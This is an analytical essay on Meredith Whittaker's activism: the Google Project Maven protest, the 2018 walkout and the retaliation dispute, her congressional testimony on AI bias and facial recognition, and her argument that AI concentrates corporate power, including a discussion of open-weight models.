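# Meredith Whittaker on refusing military AI work, corporate power and surveillance

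## The Maven protest and the case for refusing military AI work

Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the large technology companies, has been president of Signal, the non-profit behind an encrypted messaging app, since 2022. In WIRED's *Signal Is More Than Encrypted Messaging*, an August 2024 interview, she recalled joining Google in July 2006, with a degree in rhetoric and English literature, as a "consumer operations associate", a temporary job in customer support. She worked her way into the engineering group and co-founded Measurement Lab (M-Lab), which collects open data on internet performance so that outsiders can check whether service providers treat traffic evenly. She later founded a research group, Google Open Research. By 2017 she had co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and colleagues knew her as a critic whom Google allowed to say what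 she liked. In 2018 she helped lead protests against a Pentagon contract and then a worldwide walkout over sexual misconduct. According to TIME, she left in 2019 alleging retaliation, which Google denied.

The Pentagon contract was for Project Maven, and the fight over it produced the position on military AI that Whittaker still defends, that the people who build these systems should collectively refuse to build them for war. In the summer of 2018, the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt came to stand for that idea. KQED's *In a Direct Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize* describes it as the theme of two meetings that the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour advocacy group, held in San Francisco and Seattle. Speakers cited IBM, whose machines helped Nazi Germany classify and murder Jews, and argued that engineers can stop such tools from being built. Tarnoff's *The Making of the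 Tech Worker Movement* uses the hashtag to refer collectively to a series of open letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, mostly against contracts with US immigration agencies.

The idea is much older than the hashtag. Tan and Redwine (2026), in *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)*, go back to Computer People for Peace, which mobilised computer workers against the Vietnam War, and to the Polaroid workers who in 1971 organised a boycott over identity systems for apartheid South Africa. KQED and Tarnoff both attach the slogan to the coalition and its campaigns, not to any one person, and Whittaker argues for refusal in her interviews without using it, so it is safer to attribute the slogan to the movement than to her.

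### The contract and the letter

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google signed on that September, and according to Tarnoff, its managers tried to keep the deal quiet because they expected trouble. In late 2017 a colleague told Whittaker about a secret contract, and several senior engineers took their concerns up the management chain. Most of the company heard only in early 2018, when an employee wrote an unsanctioned post about the project on Google's internal social network (Kowitt, 2019, *Inside Google's Civil War*).

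An open letter from Google employees to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, began to circulate in February and reached the New York Times in April. In the letter, published as *We work for Google* (2018), the employees described Maven as a surveillance engine that takes wide-area video from US drones, detects vehicles and other objects, tracks their movements and passes the results to the Defense Department. They demanded that Google cancel the project and that it draft, publicise and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

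Google defended Maven as more limited than its critics feared. Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The letter countered that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. Executives also called the work defensive, held three town halls on the ethics of AI, and took questions at the weekly all-hands meeting. When a former Defense Department employee asked at one of these meetings how she could tell management that the contract was unacceptable, the co-founder Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask was itself a powerful voice. The organisers were not satisfied and, by Kowitt's account, made sure a Maven question came up every week, handed out stickers, and kept a count of colleagues who quit over the issue.

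About a dozen people resigned that spring. One engineer who left, Laura Nolan, worked in Ireland and said her work would have enabled later stages of Maven. Outside researchers supported the protest with their own letter, quoted in Fortune (2018), which warned of a "dangerous alliance" between companies that hold personal data from people across the world and a single country's military.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published AI principles that included a vow not to create weapons. This fell short of both demands, because Google did not cancel Maven immediately and the principles allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity. Pichai denied that the petition had forced the decision. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said later that year, adding that he had listened to the people actually building AI. Some of those people were among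 the protesters, so his own account suggests that they influenced the decision. The order of events also makes it hard to believe that Google would have dropped Maven without the protest.

### Who wrote it

In a June 2023 interview, Whittaker said that she wrote the Maven letter. The published text names no author, and Kowitt, who interviewed 32 current and former employees and quoted Whittaker among them, credits "a group of employees". The New York Times reported that, according to co-workers, an engineer named Liz Fong-Jones had earlier called attention to Maven in an internal post. The same passage, which the AI Now Institute republished, quotes Whittaker calling the discovery "a watershed moment".

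These accounts are broadly compatible. Fong-Jones could have raised the alarm inside the company, Whittaker drafted the letter, and a group revised and circulated it. But the claim that Whittaker wrote the letter rests on her own word, which neither Kowitt nor the Times passage confirms or contradicts. She claims less credit for the campaign as a whole. When WIRED's interviewer credited her with organising the protests, she said "it wasn't just me" and pointed to thousands of colleagues, including many senior AI researchers.

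### The argument for refusing together

Whittaker's case begins with her own failure as an internal critic. She had spent years explaining the social harms of AI to colleagues, and by her telling they agreed with her, but the company's decisions did not change. She says this is because Google's executives answer every quarter to a board that wants growth, so a chief executive who gave up a contract worth billions on moral grounds would not keep the job for long. She came to think that her freedom to criticise was "a pretext", something Google could point to as proof that it listened. If being right does not change the company's decisions, workers have to rely on their labour, which management cannot do without. "Without people doing it, it doesn't happen," she said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*.

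Taken literally, the middle step is too strong, because Google did drop Maven and Pichai kept his job. A weaker version still holds. A company will drop a contract once it costs more than it brings in, and staff can raise that cost. The employees made this argument in their letter, warning that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent. Tarnoff explains that this warning carried weight in 2018 because engineers were expensive to hire and train and could easily find other jobs, so managers feared bad morale even when nobody had stopped work. But staff have this leverage only while engineers are scarce, and it has little to do with the strength of their moral case.

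The obvious objection to refusing is that another contractor will take the work, as happened with Maven. Whittaker told WIRED that other companies picked up the contracts, and Palantir, a data-analysis firm, became the best known of them. The Google employees had anticipated this, writing that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the contract any less risky for Google, and that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." This is a good reason for a person to refuse even if someone else will do the work, but it doesn't show that refusing reduces drone strikes. Whittaker adds, citing Bloomberg's reporting from Ukraine, that the systems those companies built are buggy and fallible, but a buggy targeting system in use is hardly a success for the people who opposed it. Refusal can change what the military can do only if it spreads from company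 to company, which the #TechWontBuildIt letters tried to achieve.

Defenders of military work also say that democracies need these tools and that elected governments should decide how to use them. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that senior Pentagon officials believe the military should be free to use commercial AI in any lawful situation. Whittaker does not argue as a pacifist, and she counts militaries among the users who rely on Signal. She objects to Maven because it joins a company that holds vast amounts of surveillance data to the world's most lethal army, behind both government classification and corporate secrecy, so that nobody outside can hold either to account. She also objects to "signature strikes", which she calls "ad targeting but for death" because the military attacks people whose data resembles the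 profile of a militant, without knowing who they are.

This case shows what a government would have to put right before asking engineers to supply military AI, and a reader who accepts the need for such systems can still agree with that. It doesn't show that a democracy could defend itself without them.

### The argument from security

Whittaker later gave a different answer to the same objection, appealing to military interests instead of conscience. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) examine foundation models, the general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. They argue that policymakers have worried so much about whether these models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that they have neglected the uses closest to deployment, namely intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

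Their argument is mainly about the data used to train commercial models, which includes personal information that companies scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Information that helps a firm target an advertisement can also help an army find a person, so an army that uses a commercial model may be using civilians' data to make target lists. The usual controls would not keep this capability from an adversary. A US executive order then in force required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that almost no existing model had reached. Keeping a model's weights (its trained parameters) secret also offers limited protection, because attackers can extract training data or copy a model's behaviour by sending it queries and studying the replies. An army that builds on a commercial model also gives its enemies new ways to attack the systems connected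 to it. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep both military AI and personal data entirely separate from commercial foundation models.

The paper's reasoning about attacks is its strongest part, because it gives generals a reason to agree with protesters. Its evidence that foundation models are used in the field is weaker. The paper links the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy to heavy civilian deaths in Gaza, but Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that these are not foundation models. For foundation models, they rely largely on proposals and sales pitches, such as a suggestion that synthetic images could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield, or a contractor's advertisement for automatic targeting reports. A sceptic could fairly have called the danger speculative in 2024, but that became harder in 2026, when OpenAI, xAI, Google and other companies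 signed new agreements to let the Pentagon use their AI on its classified networks.

### How many employees objected

Google also told Kowitt that the activists were a small but vocal group whose opinions did not represent employees at large. The letter had about 3,100 signatures when it became public, later nearly 4,000, and eventually nearly 5,000. KQED reported that Google had more than 85,000 full-time employees, so these counts equal a little under 4, 5 and 6 per cent of that workforce. Temporary and contract staff outnumbered full-time employees by March 2019, and counting them would more than halve those percentages.

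So the signatories were a small minority, but the other employees did not necessarily approve of Maven. Workers at the 2018 coalition meetings told KQED that they feared reprisals for speaking up, and signing a petition to their own chief executive was not anonymous. Whittaker's argument does not depend on a majority, only on enough of the people whom the company would struggle to replace, and the 2018 protest had some of them. Relying on a minority means that she cannot also claim to speak for the workforce. A few thousand well-placed engineers overruled their managers on a question of national defence, and anyone who disagrees with them about Maven is entitled to object that nobody elected them.

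### What became of the pledge

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its published principles, along with a promise not to build surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 more than 600 employees, many of them from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They objected mainly to the secrecy, saying that harmful uses on a classified network "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them." According to Quartz, they also wanted full disclosure of existing military contracts and a standing ethics board that included employees.

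A day after the letter, Google confirmed that it had signed the agreement. The Next Web reported that it gives the Pentagon access to the Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to a passage quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Part of the 2018 settlement had survived, since Google had dropped out of a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February after an internal ethics review. Google now distinguishes between building a specific weapon and selling general-purpose AI to the military. *Mind the Gap* had argued that such general-purpose sales deserved far more attention.

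In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) asked current and former staff why employee protest worked in 2018 but failed eight years later. Laura Nolan, the engineer who quit over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened workers and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers. She added that Google had learned from Maven and shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made it harder for staff to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the deal. The open letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, compared with nearly 5,000 for its 2018 predecessor.

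Refusing had also become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. The AI developer Anthropic had insisted on limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering its contractors to stop using the company's products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Whittaker's theory does not easily explain Anthropic's refusal, because it leaves little room for executives who turn down military money on principle. The Pentagon's response does fit her theory, since it is the kind of pressure she says decides these matters.

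Some at Google tried persuasion again. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying internally for months. He appealed to the senior scientist Jeff Dean, drafted a framework that nobody evaluated, and messaged the chief executive directly. Managers had insisted that Google would not give in. Whittaker had also learned in 2017 that internal argument was not enough, but Turner and his colleagues had much less collective strength, and the protest turned into a series of departures. A Google director resigned in June, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. The DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori, who had spent three years there working on more efficient power grids, followed in October. She objected to Google's contracts with both the US and Israeli militaries. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she had stopped work by herself, using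 sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Google responded to the autumn resignations by saying that it reviews public-sector contracts under consistent policies, gives staff safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation, according to a BBC report relayed by 王 (2026) in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*.

Whittaker has never considered resignation a very effective tactic. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton remarked in 2023 that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, she said that it might be easier but doubted that it was more effective. Liguori's exit did not change the contracts, but it did lead to a challenge to Google's restrictions on former staff. She told the BBC that her terms of employment barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and she spoke anyway. By November, *The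 Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reported that her challenge had helped to force Google into a U-turn on gagging former staff.

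## The 2018 Google Walkout and the retaliation claim

Five months after Google decided to drop Maven, its employees protested again, in much larger numbers, over how the company treated its staff. In late October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, the former head of Android, $90 million when he left, despite finding a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. Rubin denies the misconduct. Pichai and the co-founder Larry Page apologised to employees, and Pichai said that Google had dismissed 48 people for harassment in two years, none with an exit package.

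Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at Google-owned YouTube, found this response dismissive. She suggested taking action in an email to an internal list where women discussed their experiences at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019). Her first plan was a "day without women", which within three days became a worldwide walkout open to everyone.

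The organisers published their demands in the online magazine The Cut under seven names: Stapleton, Whittaker, Tanuja Gupta, Celie O'Neil-Hart, Stephanie Parker, Erica Anderson and Amr Gaber. A Bloomberg report that Daily Maverick carried in July 2019 credits six women, perhaps because it counts only the women. Whittaker was one of a small core of organisers, and Stapleton made the first call to act.

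On 1 November people left their desks at 11:10 a.m. local time, starting in Tokyo. The usual turnout figure of 20,000 people at 50 offices comes from the organisers, according to Engadget's *Google Walkout protest included 20,000 participants Friday* (2018). The American Civil Liberties Union puts this at one in five Google employees in *There’s a Battle Brewing at Google Over Employee Speech*. That is about right for full-time staff, but contractors also took part, according to Segarra (2018) in *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*. The share of the whole workforce was probably under 12 per cent.

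Four times as many people walked out as signed the Maven letter. They also ran less risk, because the stoppage lasted about half an hour, Pichai had sent a memo supporting it, and the chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, walked out with her own team. Kowitt found that some organisers resented this support because they thought executives were trying to turn a protest into a company picnic. They asked why Porat did not use her position to meet the demands.

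### The five demands and what Google did

CNN (2018) reported the demands on the day of the walkout. The demand that made the most progress was about forced arbitration, a contract term that sends an employee's dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

| Demand | Google's response |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration in harassment and discrimination cases, and let workers bring a colleague to meetings with human resources | Ended forced arbitration for sexual harassment claims within days, and for all employees' disputes in February 2019 |
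| End inequality in pay and opportunity, and open up the data by race and gender | Mostly repeated existing diversity commitments |
| Publish a report on sexual harassment at the company | Produced an internal report, not a public one |
| Create a safe, anonymous and uniform way to report misconduct, open to contractors too | Revamped its internal reporting channels |
| Have the chief diversity officer answer directly to the chief executive, and put an employee representative on the board | Did not add an employee representative |

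Kowitt counts the demand on arbitration as the only one Google met. The organisers had asked for the change only in cases of harassment and discrimination, and the company eventually went further. This was a real concession because it let employees bring class actions in open court. But Google gave staff no say in running the company. Liz Fong-Jones, the engineer who had raised the alarm over Maven, quit soon afterwards and said the biggest disappointment was Google's refusal to give staff a board seat. The organisers also complained that the company had passed over their demands about racism.

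Accounts differ on how much the walkout was about military work. Some later summaries list Maven among its targets, along with Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. None of the five demands concerned either project. Kowitt treats both as sources of anger that had been building for months, and sees secrecy as the link between them and the Rubin payout.

Whittaker made the same connection at the time. Refinery29 (2018) reported that she told the crowd in New York that she condemned harassment and discrimination as well as "a pattern of unethical and thoughtless decision-making" over the past year. The organisers later drew a line "from Maven, to Dragonfly, to the Walkout" in a statement that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google Walkout for Real Change says if protections are rolled back*. Military work therefore helps to explain why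 Whittaker and some others were ready to organise, but it would be an overstatement to say that 20,000 people walked out over it.

### The ethics council and the letter

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI. Its members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees published an open letter opposing her appointment because of what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant views". Whittaker joined the protest and publicly criticised the appointment. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little more than a week after launching it.

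On 22 April, Whittaker and Stapleton posted a letter, co-signed by ten colleagues, to many of Google's internal mailing lists. Kowitt (2019) reported in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* that Whittaker wrote her role would change dramatically now that the council was gone. To stay at Google, she wrote, she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics, both at the company and at the AI Now Institute.

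Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout, she learned that she would be demoted and lose half of the people who reported to her. By her account, when she complained to human resources and her vice-president, her manager began to ignore her, other people took over her work, and the company told her to go on medical leave although she was not ill. Management investigated and withdrew the demotion, she said, only after she hired a lawyer.

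Google answered both women in one statement, saying "There has been no retaliation here." It said that it prohibits retaliation, investigates all allegations, and regularly gives employees and teams new assignments as business needs change. It also said that Whittaker had spent most of her time on AI Now since 2016.

The two women held a "Retaliation Town Hall" on 26 April, with a livestream for other offices. Hundreds of employees took part, and the organisers said that more than 300 people had submitted accounts of their own. Whittaker told the meeting that on 1 April Jeff Dean had approved her transfer from the cloud business to Google's research and machine intelligence group. According to Packt Hub, she said this was a few days before colleagues drafted a petition, and that the company cancelled the transfer two weeks after they sent the petition. She probably meant the petition against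 James, because the Maven letter had been in circulation since February 2018.

Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Employees Call for ‘May 1 Day of Action’* that the organisers then called for a day of action on 1 May. A couple of hundred people joined the sit-in at the New York office, where some cried as they described being punished for organising or for reporting harassment. Some employees called in sick while staying at the office, a reference to Stapleton's medical leave. Others stepped up "interview strikes", refusing to help interview and recruit new staff.

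They wanted Google to restore Whittaker's transfer, with full funding for her work, and to let Stapleton move to another team. They addressed these demands to Larry Page, who controlled the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google referred reporters to its policy against retaliation.

### Whether it was retaliation

An employer retaliates when it punishes someone for legally protected activity. To prove retaliation in the United States, a worker generally has to show that she engaged in protected activity, that her employer took an adverse action against her, and that the activity caused the action.

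The walkout fits the definition of protected activity well. A New Deal-era labour law forbids employers to punish staff for acting together over working conditions, which include sexual harassment, pay and arbitration. Google also tried to narrow this protection. According to OnLabor, a site on labour law, the company filed a second brief weeks after the walkout against a 2014 ruling by the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the law. The ruling protected employees who organised through work email, as the walkout's planners had done.

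Whittaker's case is harder because the events she describes followed the protest against James. A dispute over who advises a company on AI looks more like a matter of business policy than of working conditions. She could argue that James's views on trans people and immigrants affected colleagues who belonged to those groups, but a board or court might not have agreed. The labour law also excludes supervisors, which may have been an obstacle for both women because Stapleton managed staff and Whittaker led a research group. Civil-rights law separately protects supervisors who oppose sexual harassment, so both could have based a claim on the walkout, but that law would not clearly have covered a campaign about an advisory council.

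Ordering an employee to give up her field of work or leave the company would probably count as an adverse action, and so might the loss of a transfer that a senior executive had approved. The evidence for both is Whittaker's own account. Google's public statement gave a general reason why assignments change but did not directly address the ultimatum. That reason could be true even if a manager had said exactly what she reported.

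The two sides mainly disagree about what caused the change to Whittaker's role. It came five months after the walkout, a long gap if the walkout was the reason, but much sooner after the council protest. Her account of the transfer, if accurate, is her best evidence, because it suggests that Google was willing to have her in its AI research group until the petition circulated.

Google's best answer is that an employer may reasonably expect its employees to work mainly for it. An employer can defeat a retaliation claim by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway, and an employee who spent most of her time at an outside institute would be an obvious candidate for reassignment. But by Google's own account, the arrangement had lasted about three years. A convincing defence would have to explain why it became a problem in April 2019, and Google's general reference to changing business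 needs does not. The 300 or so accounts from colleagues suggest that fear of reprisal was widespread, but they cannot show why a particular manager made this decision.

Stapleton's claim was stronger. She said she was demoted two months after the walkout, with no protest in between that might have prompted it, and losing half her staff would clearly be an adverse action. Google backed down after her lawyer stepped in, which also supports her claim, though companies sometimes do this simply to avoid a fight. Google denied that she had been demoted and pointed out that her team had given her an award for her part in the walkout. She resigned at the end of May 2019 and received severance. KQED's *Former Google Employee Recounts Path From Enchantment to Disillusionment* (2026) is about her memoir, *Don't Be Evil*.

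Neither woman is known to have filed a formal complaint. Someone filed one in New York on the day of their letter, accusing Google of retaliating against an employee for collective action, but Eidelson and Bergen (2019), in *Google Accused of Retaliating Against Staff in New Labor Case*, could not establish who it was. The docket, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2019), lists the complainant only as an individual and ends with a letter of 13 December 2019 approving a request to withdraw the charge. The date and city would fit either woman, but also many other people at Google's New York office. The agency made no ruling in that case, and no court or agency is known to have ruled on either woman's claim.

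A formal case might not have gained Whittaker much. The NLRB can order a company to rehire illegally fired workers and pay their lost wages, but it cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable (Fortune, 2019). Google had not fired her, and she had another institution to go to. Other activists at the company got further with the agency, which in December 2020 accused Google of illegally firing two of them (Abril, 2020, *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*). The accusation was not a judgment. It makes it more plausible that Google punished organisers, but it concerned other people and other decisions.

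### The farewell note

Whittaker's last day at Google was 15 July 2019, five days after her thirteenth anniversary there. By then four of the seven walkout organisers had left. The next day the walkout group published her internal note as *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*. In it she thanked her colleagues, wrote that she had had "an amazing time", and explained that Google was no longer a place where she could continue her work on AI ethics and organising. She did not repeat the charge of retaliation.

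Her main criticism was of the role Google had given her. She wrote that she had tried to offer evidence and ways to change the company, but came to see that her presence "at the table" was more about appearing to hold an inclusive debate than about dealing with the problems. This is her interpretation of other people's motives, and the same facts allow a kinder one. The ACLU's writer had for years seen Google's tolerance of such a public critic as the mark of a mature, if problematic, institution. The retaliation claim changed that writer's mind, so the kinder interpretation depends partly on whether Google's denial of retaliation is true.

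Whittaker also called ethical principles and in-house ethical reviews "a positive step", but said that making AI just and safe would take structural change in how companies develop technology and how they are run. Later events mostly support her. Google's 2018 promise not to build weapons lasted less than seven years. The internal review before Google left the drone-swarm contest suggests that such reviews can sometimes stop a project, though. But a company can change principles it sets for itself, and Google's staff had no board seat from which to object.

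In an endnote, she identifies a practical difficulty for anyone who wants to refuse harmful work. Google sells AI to other businesses through its cloud service, and how those customers use it is largely hidden from Google's employees and the people it affects most. An engineer cannot refuse to support a use she does not know about. This was already a problem in 2019, well before the classified Pentagon agreement.

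She praised the hundreds of colleagues who were organising and refusing to stay silent about what she called leadership's "dangerous complicity", and asked them to keep going. She offered her support to those who had taken risks for others. She warned that there was only a short time to build real safeguards before AI became part of basic infrastructure. She described the labour campaign as an experiment in whether organising could address the industry's ethical crisis, and judged that tech workers had become "a force capable of making real change". The end of forced arbitration and the decision on Maven support that judgement, but her departure and Stapleton's showed that the campaign's leaders risked their jobs.

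## AI Now, Congress and the argument that AI concentrates power

Whittaker was already running the AI Now Institute when she left Google. In 2016 she and Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, led a symposium with the Obama White House on the near-term social effects of AI. They publicly launched the institute at New York University in November 2017, although Whittaker dates its founding to 2016. Its annual reports treat AI mainly as a question of labour, law and inequality. The 2017 report urged public agencies to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine, in criminal justice, health care, welfare and education. The institute is now independent of the university. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run it, and Whittaker is its chief adviser.

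All three also worked for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. Its chair, Lina Khan, announced Whittaker's appointment as senior adviser on AI in November 2021, and Whittaker left in September 2022 to join Signal. Advisers do not vote on cases, so it is hard to credit her with any particular FTC decision. Her two appearances before Congress are much better documented.

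### Bias, detention and whistleblowers

On 26 June 2019, less than three weeks before her last day at Google, Whittaker testified before the House science committee. *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2019) lists AI systems that fail the people with least power, including speech recognition that works better for masculine voices and diagnostic tools that do not work on dark skin. In Arkansas, a faulty program cut the home care of chronically ill patients so much that some lay in their own waste. Legal Aid lawyers exposed the error by suing and auditing the program.

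Better engineering could have prevented the Arkansas disaster, but not the harm in another of Whittaker's cases. The US immigration agency ICE used a risk-assessment program to advise officers whether to detain immigrants or release them on bond. In 2017 the agency altered the program so that it could only recommend detention. The program then did what the agency wanted, and a test for bias would not have changed the agency's goal. Whittaker reported that ICE detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history that year, over three times as many as the year before. The software cannot account for the whole rise, because the new administration was also pursuing detention much more aggressively.

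She asked Congress to require algorithmic impact assessments, in which a company or agency examines a system's likely effects with public input before adopting it. She also wanted vendors to waive trade secrecy and companies to disclose the names of the systems that make decisions about consumers.

Her last request was for stronger protection for whistleblowers and "conscientious objectors" in technology companies. This would have filled the gap in labour law that her own protest over the ethics council exposed. She explained why whistleblowers are valuable but did not specify which work an engineer could refuse, or whether the employer could then move that engineer to another job.

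### Why accuracy is not enough

Whittaker returned to Congress on 15 January 2020 for a House oversight hearing on facial recognition. In her *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2020), she cited many errors. In eight police trials in London, an average of 96 per cent of the alerts were false matches. In Florida, prosecutors used a low-confidence match against Willie Allen Lynch and kept its weakness from his lawyers.

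She then argued that fixing the errors would not make the technology acceptable, because its users are mostly police forces, employers and landlords, and the people they scan have little say. In Brooklyn, tenants of the Atlantic Plaza Towers fought their landlord's plan to replace key fobs with face scanners, complaining that he had already used video footage to harass them. A perfectly accurate scanner would have made such harassment easier. Whittaker quoted the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who calls facial recognition "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets."

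Whittaker objects to relying on audits because their results depend on which images are used. An auditor runs the system on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled test images, and counts the correct answers. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark that shaped the field, contains more than 13,000 news photographs, of which 77 per cent show men and 81 per cent show light-skinned people. A system could therefore score well on it and still fail on many women and people with darker skin. An auditor who compares only men with women will also miss a gap between races. Gathering more varied faces can be exploitative. Whittaker cited reports that a Google project offered homeless people with darker skin $5 for their face data.

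A vendor that passes a narrow test can advertise its product as safe and fair, whatever the buyer does with it. Whittaker called this "checkbox certification". She still considered standards a step in the right direction, but she wanted Congress to halt government and commercial use in areas such as policing, schools and employment until researchers had studied the risks and adequate rules were in place. She also wanted a ban on making any important decision about a person with systems that supposedly read emotions.

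By contrast, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, advised the committee that Congress should support commercial use of facial recognition, according to ITIF's *Congress Should Support, Not Hinder Commercial Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). He testified that newer algorithms are more accurate than older ones, according to ITIF's *Facial Surveillance Draws Bipartisan Concern in Congress* (2020). Greater accuracy would help someone in Lynch's position, but not the Brooklyn tenants.

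A supporter of the technology could answer that Congress can forbid a landlord's abuses without stopping everyone else. Whittaker would reply that such a law is hard to enforce because contracts are secret and people often do not know they have been scanned. This is a good argument for disclosure. Whether it justifies a halt depends on how much people would lose if useful applications stopped too, and she says little about that in her statement.

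### The argument about power

Both statements contain parts of an argument that Whittaker has continued to develop:

1. Building and selling a large AI system takes huge amounts of data and computing power, and a way to reach customers.
2. A few companies have all of these, largely because of what she calls the surveillance business model, which means earning money by collecting data about people and using or selling what it reveals.
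3. Ethics codes, audits and freely available models leave those companies in control.
4. Change therefore has to come from organised workers, the people whom AI systems affect, and the law.

She told Congress in 2019 that many of AI's core techniques were decades old, and that the change was in data and computing power. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she wrote that the past decade's celebrated advances were not due to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. The AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* dates the shift to around 2012, when it became clear that existing algorithms improved substantially with more data and processing power, and the largest companies moved to hire the talent. For example, Facebook used its own users' photographs to build DeepFace, the facial recognition system that first showed what training on a massive set of faces could do.

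Whittaker plays down scientific advances too much. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017, and without it the extra data and chips would have achieved much less. But Google researchers invented it, so this correction does little to weaken her argument that AI concentrates power.

Her claim about surveillance is less convincing for language models than for facial recognition. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes her telling Slate that the companies' data was "gathered through surveillance, or some variant of the surveillance business model". Even "some variant" is a poor description of encyclopedias and old novels. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers by training largely on text from the web and books, without first building a large advertising business. Her argument is strongest on computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic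 took investment and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Whittaker had described this dependence in 2019, when she told Congress that most AI start-ups spend much of their budgets renting infrastructure from those three companies.

She argued that ethics codes do not change who is in control, and gave Google as an example. The company promised in 2018 not to build technology that violates human-rights principles, yet it kept developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine. In her view, the promise had little effect, and any credit for the project's apparent cancellation belonged to workers and public outcry.

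### What open models change

In a 2024 Nature paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West examine the data, labour, development tools and computing power behind AI and conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power. They accept that openness can make a system easier to inspect, reuse and extend. But they reject many people's hope that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, will loosen the largest companies' hold on AI.

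In *Open Source* (2026), an interview published that February, Whittaker called the idea "narrative arbitrage". She meant that AI companies benefit from the good name of open-source software, which arguably did spread power, even though AI still needs data, labour and infrastructure on a huge scale. She also complained that technical terms had decayed into "vibes". But open-source AI does have a precise definition, released in October 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard for software (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025). It requires a developer to provide code, parameters and information about the training data, and to let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. Her complaint is therefore fair against companies that release only the weights and call them open source, but not against everyone who uses the term.

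Open-weight models had become much stronger by the end of 2026. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, The Next Web reported in October (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI reported that Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent (*Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, December 2026). A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

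A hospital or ministry that downloads one of these models can keep its records on its own machines, and the developer cannot later raise the price or switch the model off. Whittaker acknowledges the benefit for confidentiality but gives too little weight to this independence from the developer, which is a real but limited transfer of power.

It is limited because having a model is different from controlling the infrastructure behind it. Running a trillion-parameter model takes specialised chips that most organisations would have to rent, and training its successor takes many more. Amazon can give Ergo away and still charge customers for the computers they run it on, so Ergo supports Whittaker's argument more than it weakens it. Kimi also fits her argument, because she describes AI as having two poles of power, the United States and China. Mistral is harder to explain, because it is based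 in neither country and did not grow out of a giant consumer platform, yet it trained a model of this size.

Whittaker's conclusion that change must come from workers, affected people and law is too narrow, because competitors can also bring it about. Law still matters most for the infrastructure, since a competition authority can act against a dominant cloud provider, which people can't do by downloading a model.

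### AI Now's own funding

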